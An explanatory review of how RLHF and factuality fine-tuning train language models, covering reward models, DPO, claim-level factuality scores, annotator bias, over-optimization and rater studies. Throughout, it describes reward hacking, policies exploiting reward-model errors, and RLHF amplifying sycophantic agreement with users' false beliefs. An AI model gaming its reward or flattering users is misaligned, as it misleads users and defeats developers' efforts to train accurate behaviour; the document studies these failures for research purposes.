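# Annotator bias and overfitting when language models are trained on human feedback and factuality scores

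## How models are trained on human preferences and on factuality scores

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a vast body of writing, and this pre-training gives it broad knowledge but no reliable habit of answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares two models' responses to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been pre-trained, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had received further training, answered in two sentences that gave Bush's name and his dates in office.

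This further training is called post-training, and two forms of it affect whether a model's answers are true. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that human raters prefer. Factuality fine-tuning trains it to make true statements more often and produce fewer hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements presented as fact. Both methods train the model to raise a score that stands in for what developers want. In RLHF the score is a prediction of human preference, and in factuality fine-tuning it is usually an automatic estimate of accuracy.

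Much factuality fine-tuning uses no human preference labels. For example, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) generated all of their training comparisons automatically in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. A finding that human raters favour confident prose would matter a good deal for RLHF but would not apply directly to models trained this way. The evidence on RLHF therefore has to be considered separately from the evidence on factuality scores.

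### The preference pipeline

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of its earlier model GPT-3, set the pattern for training on human preferences in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers. The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which labelers wrote good answers to prompts and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.

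Next, labelers produced the preference data by ranking between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. These labels are relative. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer is often just the better of those offered, and every answer in the comparison may be wrong. The labels also depend on the developers' instructions. OpenAI's labelers prioritized helpfulness to the user when they made the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness when they judged the finished models. Any two labelers agreed on about 73% of comparisons.

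A reward model turns the comparisons into a score. It is a language model with its last layer changed so that it returns a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, while a difference of 1 in favor of one response gives it about 73%, and a difference of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices the labelers made. The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so no particular value of r means "true" or "good enough".

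In the last step the developers train the policy, which is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. InstructGPT's policy practised on about 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels. It wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization made high-scoring answers likelier. The reward model thus had to stand in for the labelers on text they had never read. To keep that text from straying too far from what the reward model was built on, developers commonly maximise

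expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. It is zero while the policy is unchanged. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, so an answer that has become ten times likelier has its reward lowered by about 2.3β. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for this KL penalty. It keeps the policy near the kinds of answers that the reward model scores accurately, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The penalty for a given KL divergence is the same whether the policy has moved towards accurate answers or towards confident but empty ones.

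Rafailov and colleagues also found a simpler way to pursue the same objective, direct preference optimization (DPO). For any given reward r, the best policy's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Conversely, the reward for which a given policy is best equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for the answer to the starting model's, plus a term that is the same for all answers to a prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so developers can put the policy itself into the formula and train it directly on the labeled pairs. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. DPO needs no separate reward model and no fresh answers during training,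 but like the longer pipeline, it trains the policy toward whatever the raters preferred.

By September 2026, RLHF was only one component of post-training. Lambert lists it alongside SFT and a newer method that uses software to check answers in domains such as mathematics. Many teams also let another AI model make the comparisons. It is unknown how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people rather than machines.

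### Scoring factuality claim by claim

Checking facts by hand is too slow and expensive for training at scale. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid people about $4 to check each short biography, then automated the process. A language model splits an answer into short statements that each contain one piece of information. A checking model then compares each statement with passages from a knowledge source, such as Wikipedia, and marks it as supported or not. The score is the answer's factual precision, the fraction of its statements that are supported.

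Tian and colleagues use an error-ridden biography of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma to show how a text is split into claims. A shortened version might read: "Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris in 1951. He is a flutist and has performed at the Sydney Opera House."

| Claim | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Ma was born in Paris | Supported |
| Ma was born in 1951 | Not supported (he was born in 1955) |
| Ma is a flutist | Not supported (he is a cellist) |
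| Ma has performed at the Sydney Opera House | Supported only if the source mentions it |

The biography scores 25% with a source that doesn't mention Sydney and 50% with one that mentions a concert there, although neither the biography nor Ma's life has changed. Min and colleagues chose this definition because sources can conflict and readers differ in which ones they trust. They also assume that it is never debatable whether the source supports a claim, that the source does not contradict itself, and that all claims have equal weight, so naming the wrong instrument lowers the score as much as giving the wrong year.

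Precision can also go up when a model writes less. A biography consisting only of "Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris" scores 100%, and FActScore's average excludes prompts that the model declines to answer. Min and colleagues show a biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but omits how she became queen.

Later scores add a measure of completeness. The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), as *HalluLens* (2025) describes it, checks claims against Google Search results and reports F1@K. Here recall, R, is the number of supported claims divided by a target number K, with a ceiling of 1, and P is precision:

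F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

If K is 4 and the source does not mention Sydney, a corrected biography with the right year and instrument has three supported claims out of four, so P, R and F1@K are all 0.75. The one-sentence biography has perfect precision but a recall of 0.25, so its F1@K is 0.4. F1@K therefore ranks the fuller biography higher, although precision alone would rank it lower.

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) keeps Google Search and F1@K but extracts only claims about events or states that someone could check, ignoring advice, opinion and fiction. It groups contradicted and inconclusive claims together as "unsupported". When people checked 320 claims against search results, they found 176 supported, 135 inconclusive and nine contradicted, so an unsupported claim is usually one that the search results neither confirmed nor contradicted. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore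 with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

To train on such a score, Tian and colleagues took ten biographies of each of 296 well-known people, written by the model Llama-1-7B, and scored them with FActScore. In each pair about the same person, the higher-scoring biography counted as the preferred one. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so this gives up to 13,320 comparisons for DPO without human raters. They also tried a second score that needs no reference text. Software turns each claim into a question, such as what instrument Ma plays, and a model answers it 20 times. The share of answers that match the most common one becomes the claim's truth score. This works to the extent that models are more consistent when they are right, but if a model gives the same wrong birth year all 20 times, the claim still gets the highest possible score.

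Factuality scoring without human raters still depends on people's choices of reference source, checking model and prompts. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google Search with Wikipedia in the SAFE procedure. Its counts of supported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, but its counts of unsupported claims, the ones training is meant to remove, correlated at only 0.82. When Min and colleagues used ChatGPT as the checker, most of its errors were accepting unsupported claims. Min and colleagues also found that ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% to 16% as its subjects became rarer. Everyone in Tian and colleagues' biographies had a Wikipedia page, so training on them gave no direct reward for accuracy about more obscure people. Human preferences can also influence training indirectly if the starting model or the checker was itself trained with RLHF.

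### Four ways for a biography writer to go wrong

Suppose a company uses RLHF to train a language model to write biographies. Its raters cannot look up every date, and they tend to pick the more confidently worded version.

Annotator bias here is the raters' preference for confident wording, as reflected in the labels. Given two biographies with the same errors, raters choose the one without "probably" in it. A reward model that predicts their choices well must score confident wording higher, so it has the bias before anyone trains the policy. More labels from the same raters would only make it reproduce the bias more exactly.

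A reward model overfits when it learns coincidences in its training data, a problem unrelated to what raters like. For example, it might learn that the winning biography of Ma happened to open with his birthplace, and then do no better than chance on violinists who weren't in its training data. Testing the model on new comparisons reveals this. Ouyang and colleagues' reward model overfitted when they shuffled all comparisons into one pool, because the same answers appeared repeatedly. They fixed this by keeping each prompt's comparisons together. Their SFT model also overfitted after one pass through the data, as measured by its loss on held-out examples, but they trained it for 16 passes because longer training raised both its reward-model scores and its human ratings.

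They also tested for overfitting to particular labelers by dividing the labelers into five groups, training reward models on four and testing them on the fifth. These models predicted 69.6% of the unseen group's choices, against 72.4% for the groups in the training data. So the reward models had learned much more than individual labelers' quirks. But this test would not detect a preference for confident prose that all five groups shared.

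With over-optimization, the policy earns a higher reward on new names as well as old ones, but the biographies don't always improve. Early in training, it might drop rambling sentences, which makes the biographies better. Later, it might drop every honest approximation such as "around 1955", which makes them worse even as the reward keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this kind of rise and fall in a simulation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes overfitting, where one measure diverges between two sets of examples, from over-optimization, where two measures diverge from each other.

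Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting a flaw in it, without doing the intended task any better. For example, if adding "It is well documented that" to the start of any sentence raises its score, the policy might begin every sentence that way. Over-optimization is a pattern in how a training run progresses, and reward hacking is one possible cause of it.

The literature does not use "over-optimization" and "reward hacking" consistently. Gao and colleagues call over-optimization of reward models a special case of reward hacking, while Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the two as near-synonyms. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimizing an imperfect stand-in leads to poor results on the true reward.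 *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines "poor" as worse than the starting policy. If accuracy is the true reward, and the biography writer's accuracy rises from 60% to 70% and then falls to 65%, the training has over-optimized, but by that standard no reward hacking has occurred. A fall to 55% would count as both over-optimization and reward hacking.

Gao and colleagues separate the mismatch between the reward model and the labels from the mismatch between the labels and what people intend. More comparisons and larger reward models reduce the first mismatch but not the second, which is where annotator bias lies. A KL penalty only limits how far the policy can exploit either mismatch, and without some such limit, training can enlarge a small bias in the labels. A policy trained on a factuality score can also over-optimize, for instance by writing only one safe sentence about each person, even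 if raters' preferences played no part in the score.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

An overconfident biography looks the same whichever of these causes produced it, so identifying the cause depends on how a study was designed. Simulations like that of Gao and colleagues replace the human labelers with a large "gold" reward model, which lets researchers measure exactly how far the trained policy has drifted from the gold model's standard. Because no humans provide the labels, researchers cannot learn from these simulations whether human labels match human intent, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. Mathematical results are limited in a similar way, because they establish only what follows from their assumptions, which need separate support.

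Experiments that vary only how confident an answer sounds can show that raters prefer confidence, but not that this preference carries over to a model trained on their ratings. Audits of preference datasets and reward models provide evidence closer to the trained model. However, confident answers may also be correct more often, so a correlation between confidence and preference does not prove bias.

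Before-and-after tests measure a finished model, but developers often change the data, prompts and training method all at once, which makes it hard to tell which change caused a difference. Controlled fine-tuning experiments can identify a cause by varying one ingredient, but they usually involve smaller models and narrower tasks than the ones people use every day. Trials of factuality training can be misleading when the same score is used for training and evaluation. Tian and colleagues built one set of preferences with FActScore and then evaluated the results with the FActScore procedure, so a gain could partly reflect a better fit to the score as well as greater accuracy. Independent reproductions help, especially when they use a different checker. Evidence from deployed systems shows what reaches the public, but outsiders can seldom tell which part of the training was responsible.

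## Theory and simulation of how training enlarges errors in the reward

Researchers have analyzed annotator bias mathematically by assuming that the reward model matches the raters perfectly. They have used simulations to study mismatches between the reward model and the labels. In both cases, they found that optimizing the reward harder can enlarge initially small errors.

### How optimization amplifies a preference for agreement

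Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study when training makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy, in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In one example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, hesitantly, that the answer is probably yes. The model can agree or correct the mistake. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as the probability that the model agrees, averaged over prompts that signal a false belief.

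Their analysis starts from the same result as DPO, that the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. Here β is still the penalty weight, so a smaller β means stronger optimization, but they use β for the inverse of that weight.

Call the multiplier w, and let g be 1 for an answer that shows some behavior, such as agreeing, and 0 for an answer that doesn't. For any prompt, the theorem is

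change in the frequency of the behavior = Cov(g, w) / E(w)

The covariance and the average E(w) are both computed over the starting model's answers. E(w) is always positive, so the behavior becomes more common exactly when its covariance with the weight is positive, meaning that answers that show the behavior have a higher average weight than answers that don't. The theorem also applies to behaviors other than agreement. For example, g could mark confident wording.

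Suppose that whenever raters compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one, they pick the agreeing one 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then puts the reward for agreeing ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41, above the reward for correcting. At β = 1, each agreeing answer gets 1.5 times the weight of a correcting one. If the starting model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, the trained model's rate is

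(0.3 × 1.5) / (0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 1) = 39%

A smaller β raises the factor of 1.5 to the power 1/β, so it grows quickly.

| β | Relative weight of an agreeing answer | Agreement after training, from 30% | Agreement after training, from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% | 0.15% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 76% | 0.75% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 96% | 5.5% |

Every row uses the same labels. A model that began by agreeing half the time would agree 60% of the time at β = 1, which matches the raters' split. With a weaker penalty, it would agree more often than the raters chose agreement, because it would earn more reward by giving the higher-scoring kind of answer nearly every time.

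The last column shows why a model that almost never agrees at the start barely moves. Training reweights answers that the model already gives, and for a behavior with starting frequency p the theorem becomes

change = p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀) / E(w)

where w₁ and w₀ are the average weights of answers with and without the behavior. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.21 when p is 0.3 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.001. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge largely escapes the amplification. That protection weakens under strong optimization, though. At β = 0.1, agreement goes from one answer in 1,000 to about one in 18.

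When the penalty is strong enough that the policy moves only a little, w is approximately 1 + r/β, and whether agreement increases depends only on whether agreeing answers have a higher mean reward than correcting ones. In the 60/40 example, this approximation gives an increase of 0.21 × ln 1.5 / β. At β = 1 that is 8.5 percentage points, close to the exact 9.1, but at β = 0.1 it would put agreement above 100%.

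Under stronger optimization, a few answers with very high rewards can affect the outcome more than the average rewards do. In an example adapted from Shapira and colleagues, every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 19 in 20 corrections have a reward of 0 and the twentieth, which is unusually good, has a reward of 3. Corrections therefore average only 0.15. From a starting rate of 30%, agreement rises to 37% at β = 1 but falls to 13% under the stronger optimization of β = 0.5, where the best corrections get a weight of about 403. Similarly, a few very appealing flattering answers could increase sycophancy even if the reward favored correction on average.

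Developers can also apply a reward model without further training, by sampling N answers and returning the one with the highest reward. This best-of-N method changes the behavior's frequency by N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. U depends only on rank, so the size of the reward gap has no effect. If every agreeing answer outscored every correction, even slightly, best-of-N would return a correction only when all N samples were corrections. If the starting model agreed 30% of the time, best-of-4 would agree 76% of the time and best-of-9 96%.

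### From raters' choices to the reward gap

Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can raise the reward of one type of answer relative to the other. Shapira and colleagues compute the log-odds that raters pick the agreeing answer in each such pair, then average over the pairs. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, this average equals the mean reward of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting ones.

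Counting how often raters prefer agreement can give a different result from averaging the log-odds. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth is so wrong that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters still choose agreement in 54% of comparisons. But the log-odds are about +0.41 for 60% and −4.6 for 1%, which gives an average of −0.09, so the learned reward is slightly higher for corrections. An audit that counted only wins would get the direction of the effect wrong.

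Real preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry model. The model requires the log-odds of A beating C to equal the log-odds of A beating B plus those of B beating C. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers that breaks this rule. In it, raters favor agreement by the log-odds measure, but the best-fitting reward favors correction. They also prove that a large enough bias carries over to the reward even when the model fits moderately poorly. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, the 60/40 bias must produce a reward gap as long as the reward model's predicted probabilities are off by less than about 3.6 percentage points on average.

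The bias in this analysis is a preference for the user's view, whatever it is. Raters could favor answers that agree with a climate skeptic when a skeptic asks and with an activist when an activist asks, so balancing a dataset between the two sides of an issue would not remove the bias. Shapira and colleagues rely on earlier audits for evidence that raters favor agreement. They conjecture, but do not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, because people with a mistaken belief may prefer to see it confirmed. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies similar Bradley-Terry reasoning to bias from shifts in the rater's own state.

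### Reward gaps in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often actual reward models favor agreement, using questions from benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. They added either a hesitant suggestion from the user or a challenge to the model's first answer, such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones, then scored all 128 with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. The reward models ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

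Answers that agreed with the user had a higher mean reward than answers that corrected the user on roughly 30–40% of prompts, so the reward models favored correction on most prompts. The proportion was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged a previous answer. Whether training with these reward models would raise sycophancy overall depends on how many prompts have a higher reward for agreement, how large the reward gaps are, and how often the starting model agrees.

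Shapira and colleagues then applied best-of-N to a different model's answers. As N grew, sycophantic answers became more common on prompts where the measured gap favored agreement and rarer on prompts where it favored correction. Some of this correspondence is automatic because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers, but the result still shows that a gap measured on one model's answers carries over to another's. A Llama 3 model trained with proximal policy optimization was also more sycophantic than its SFT starting point, although that comparison involves only one pair of models.

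Part of the gap may come from style. The instruction to support the user can make answers more assertive or encouraging as well as more agreeable, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. Also, at least one of the prompts, a question about the model's favorite color that suggests blue, contains no false belief.

### A penalty on agreement

As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a given prompt is

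λ = β ln(w₁ / w₀)

or zero if this is negative. In the 60/40 example the ratio of weights is 1.5^(1/β), so λ equals ln 1.5 at every β, and agreement stays at 30%. The penalty prevents an increase but doesn't correct the sycophancy that the starting model already has. Among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, the one it produces is closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy. In that sense it sacrifices as little as possible of what else RLHF taught the model.

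Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty. Training one would require a way to tell when the user is wrong and a detector that distinguishes agreement from neutrality. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector could learn forms of agreement that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

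The theorems also assume unlimited preference data and a policy that exactly optimizes its objective. With finite data, a reward model makes errors of its own, and a policy can exploit those too.

### The rise and fall of the true reward

Gao and colleagues isolated these errors in their simulation by using InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" model and treating its score as the true reward. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies, mostly without a KL penalty, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

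The proxy score climbed while the true reward rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the following formula fitted the reinforcement-learning results:

true reward = d(a − c log d)

The constants a and c depend on the experiment, and c governs how quickly the returns diminish. The slope of the curve is a − c − c log d. Setting it to zero gives log d = a/c − 1, so the peak is at

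d = exp(a/c − 1)

and the true reward there is c × d. For the illustrative values a = 1 and c = 0.5, the peak is at d = e, or about 2.72.

| KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 16 | 4 | 1.23 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | −1.51 |

Gao and colleagues set the starting policy's average reward to 0 and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so this peak represents a gain of 1.36 standard deviations. The curve is fairly flat near the top, so stopping somewhat early or late reduces the gain only slightly. Continuing far beyond the peak erases the gain and then makes the policy worse than before training. In their experiments, larger reward models had a smaller c and almost the same a. Reducing c from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example moves the peak to a KL divergence of about 20 and raises it to 1.79.

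The formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. Best-of-N followed a different curve, d(a − cd), with its own constants. Gao and colleagues chose that curve using values of N up to 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results for N up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. In other experiments, the researchers had seen policies produce very long answers for this kind of reason. Random noise in the proxy cannot easily explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then, on average,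 1 point above average in true reward. As the proxy score increases, the average true reward increases half as much and never declines.

More comparisons improved the results, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised true reward substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not raise it. A larger policy gained less from optimization because it started out better, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one's.

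Opinions differ on how much the KL penalty helps. Lambert writes that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimization at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on training settings.

Lambert also describes a 2022 experiment that used a preference dataset instead of a synthetic judge. The experimenters split the dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimized a policy against one of the reward models. After about 150,000 training samples, the policy's score kept rising on that reward model but not on the other. The policy was evidently exploiting errors peculiar to one reward model. Like InstructGPT's test on held-out labelers, the experiment would not have detected a bias common to both halves.

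The true reward doesn't always rise early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a legal-reasoning run in which the proxy reward encouraged surface features such as citations and legal jargon. The proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 over about 15,000 scored answers, while the true reward stayed around zero. Optimizing a proxy produces early gains in the true reward only if the two are correlated at the start, as they were for Gao and colleagues, whose proxies learned from the gold model's own labels.

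### Over-optimization without a separate reward model

DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this avoids the problem, both for DPO and for IPO and SLiC, two related methods with different loss functions. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β for each method. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset.

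For all three methods, win rates tended to rise and then fall as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a weak penalty often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. Their decline therefore began before the models had seen any example twice, which makes simple memorization an unlikely cause. The smallest model over-optimized almost immediately, while the largest one trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Correcting for length did not solve the problem. Among models of the same size, accuracy at ranking preference pairs was a poor predictor of summary quality.

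Gao and colleagues' formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the data support a curve with a peak but don't determine its exact form. GPT-4 also stood in for human judges here, much as the gold model did in the earlier simulation.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to preference pairs that leave much of the policy undetermined. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, A, B and C, to which the starting model gives equal probability. One rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody judges C. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, so it is lowest whenever the two are equal, whether the policy gives them 50% each or gives them 1% each and C the other 98%. In a small artificial task with a single preference pair,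 DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to answers outside the data.

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) cites evidence that methods using a fixed set of training answers deteriorate more than those that sample new answers from the policy as it changes. It hypothesizes that the fixed answers don't restrain the policy properly once it has moved away from them. By 2026, over-optimization in DPO had become a standard finding, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) presents it alongside Gao and colleagues' original result.

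### What more data and repeated rounds can achieve

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one. With M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, they found that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

When K is the smaller quantity, the gain grows with √K, which is the d of the earlier formula. The data limit the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the labels cannot help a policy find anything better than the best of those. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of n answers is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, which grows very slowly with n. By the formula alone, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by only about 11%.

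Aouad and colleagues tested how peak true reward depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M accounted for about 95–99% of the variation in the peak, although log M fitted about equally well for the smallest proxies. The pattern persisted when random noise changed about a third of the labels. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and left tests with human preferences and policy training to future work.

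Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds adds c × d × log k to the true reward. In the example with a = 1 and c = 0.5, three rounds would raise the reward at d = e from 1.36 to 2.85. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds in a simulation with a gold model. Over-optimization diminished from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach, though it made optimization somewhat less flexible.

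### Why these safeguards do little against bias

More comparisons and repeated rounds do not remove annotator bias, and simulations that score policies with a gold model cannot detect it. If the gold model favored agreement, the simulation would count a more sycophantic policy as an improvement.

A limit on KL divergence is also a weak defense because, as Gao and colleagues note, small, well-targeted changes to a policy can alter its behavior substantially with little divergence. In the 60/40 example, raising agreement from 30% to 76% takes a KL divergence of about 0.46 on the prompts that contain a false belief, and raising it to 96% takes about 1.0. The average over all prompts would be lower, since most contain no false belief. The illustrative curve for the true reward peaks at a divergence of 7.4, so a developer who stopped training at that peak could still have a policy that agrees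 with nearly every false belief.

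## Studies of what human raters notice and prefer

The theorems and simulations take raters' choices as given, so explaining a biased choice requires studying the raters. Suppose a rater prefers a biography of Yo-Yo Ma that confidently states he was born in 1951 to one that says he was "probably" born in 1955. The rater may not know that 1951 is wrong, or may know but consider it a small flaw in a well-written biography. Or they may like confident prose for its own sake, and would have picked the same biography even if both had said 1955.

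Raters may miss an error, notice it but give it little weight, or prefer confident prose. All three produce the same label, but they need different remedies. Raters who can't see an error need evidence, training or expertise. Raters who see errors but give them little weight need different instructions or a separate score for accuracy. Fact-checking doesn't correct a preference for confident prose when two answers are equally accurate, so developers have to balance the style of the answers they compare or correct the reward afterwards.

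### How much factual errors count in overall scores

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had two groups of crowdworkers judge the same 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some of these texts were written by four language models and others came from existing datasets. One group marked each text for ten types of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request. The other group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Using separate groups prevented the error checklist from influencing the overall scores.

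A regression then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, far more than factual errors or errors that misrepresented the user's request. Four of the ten error types had no weight, but these were the rarest, so the result doesn't mean that raters would overlook harmful or ungrammatical text.

The low weight on factual errors has at least two possible explanations. First, the people giving overall scores were not told to check facts, and an error they missed could not lower their score. Second, the error markers found facts hard to judge, since finding a wrong date takes more research than recognizing a refusal. When several of them marked the same text, their agreement was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals, on a scale that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. Random mistakes in the error marks would shrink the estimated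 weight even if raters cared a great deal about accuracy. The regression therefore shows that an overall score carries little information about factual accuracy, but not whether raters missed the errors or didn't mind them.

Asking raters to look for errors seems to change their scores. Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores from the group that had used the checklist, and these correlated more strongly with almost every type of error than scores from raters who had not used it. The checklist may have made raters notice more errors or take them more seriously, and some raters may just have wanted their overall scores to agree with the errors they had marked.

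Raters' general impressions of an answer can affect even a separate score for accuracy. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included in some pairs an answer to a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no less accurate. Crowdworkers still marked more factual errors in them, although they were told to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that once people decide an answer is bad, they are more likely to think it contains mistakes.

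### Confident wording and missed errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the answers. Hidden instructions told the models to respond cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Other versions used simple or complex language. Because changing the tone might also change how many errors an answer contained, the researchers annotated 300 examples for each error type themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table gives the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

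| Version of the answer | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers marked the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the assertive ones, the reverse of what the authors found. They marked errors at 57% of the authors' rate in cautious answers, 21% in ordinary ones and 9% in assertive ones, even though they had been instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Complex language had no comparable effect on them.

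These figures are rough. The "experts" were Hosking and colleagues themselves, who knew the hypothesis and acknowledge that their annotations are not strictly unbiased. The 300 examples were split among five versions, leaving about 60 answers each, so the gap between 12.5% and 24.6% is about seven answers. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, which helps explain why the authors found fewer errors in them, but not why the crowdworkers found more.

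The study's method of combining votes probably also overstates how often individual raters miss errors. Each answer's mark was the majority vote of about four people, with ties counting as half an error. If each person independently had a 25% chance of noticing an error, the combined marks would capture only about 16% of errors.

### Features that raters like for their own sake

A third group of crowdworkers rated how assertive each answer sounded. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, and complexity at 0.53. The cause could run either way, since people may score an answer higher because it sounds assured, or find it assured because they already think it is good. The hidden instructions offer some causal evidence, because assertive versions received slightly higher quality scores than ordinary ones and cautious versions received the lowest. But the instructions changed content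 as well as tone. The cautious version of one model, asked how to make sloe gin, said it knew little about the subject and explained how to make regular gin instead. A rater could reasonably give that answer a lower score without being biased toward confidence.

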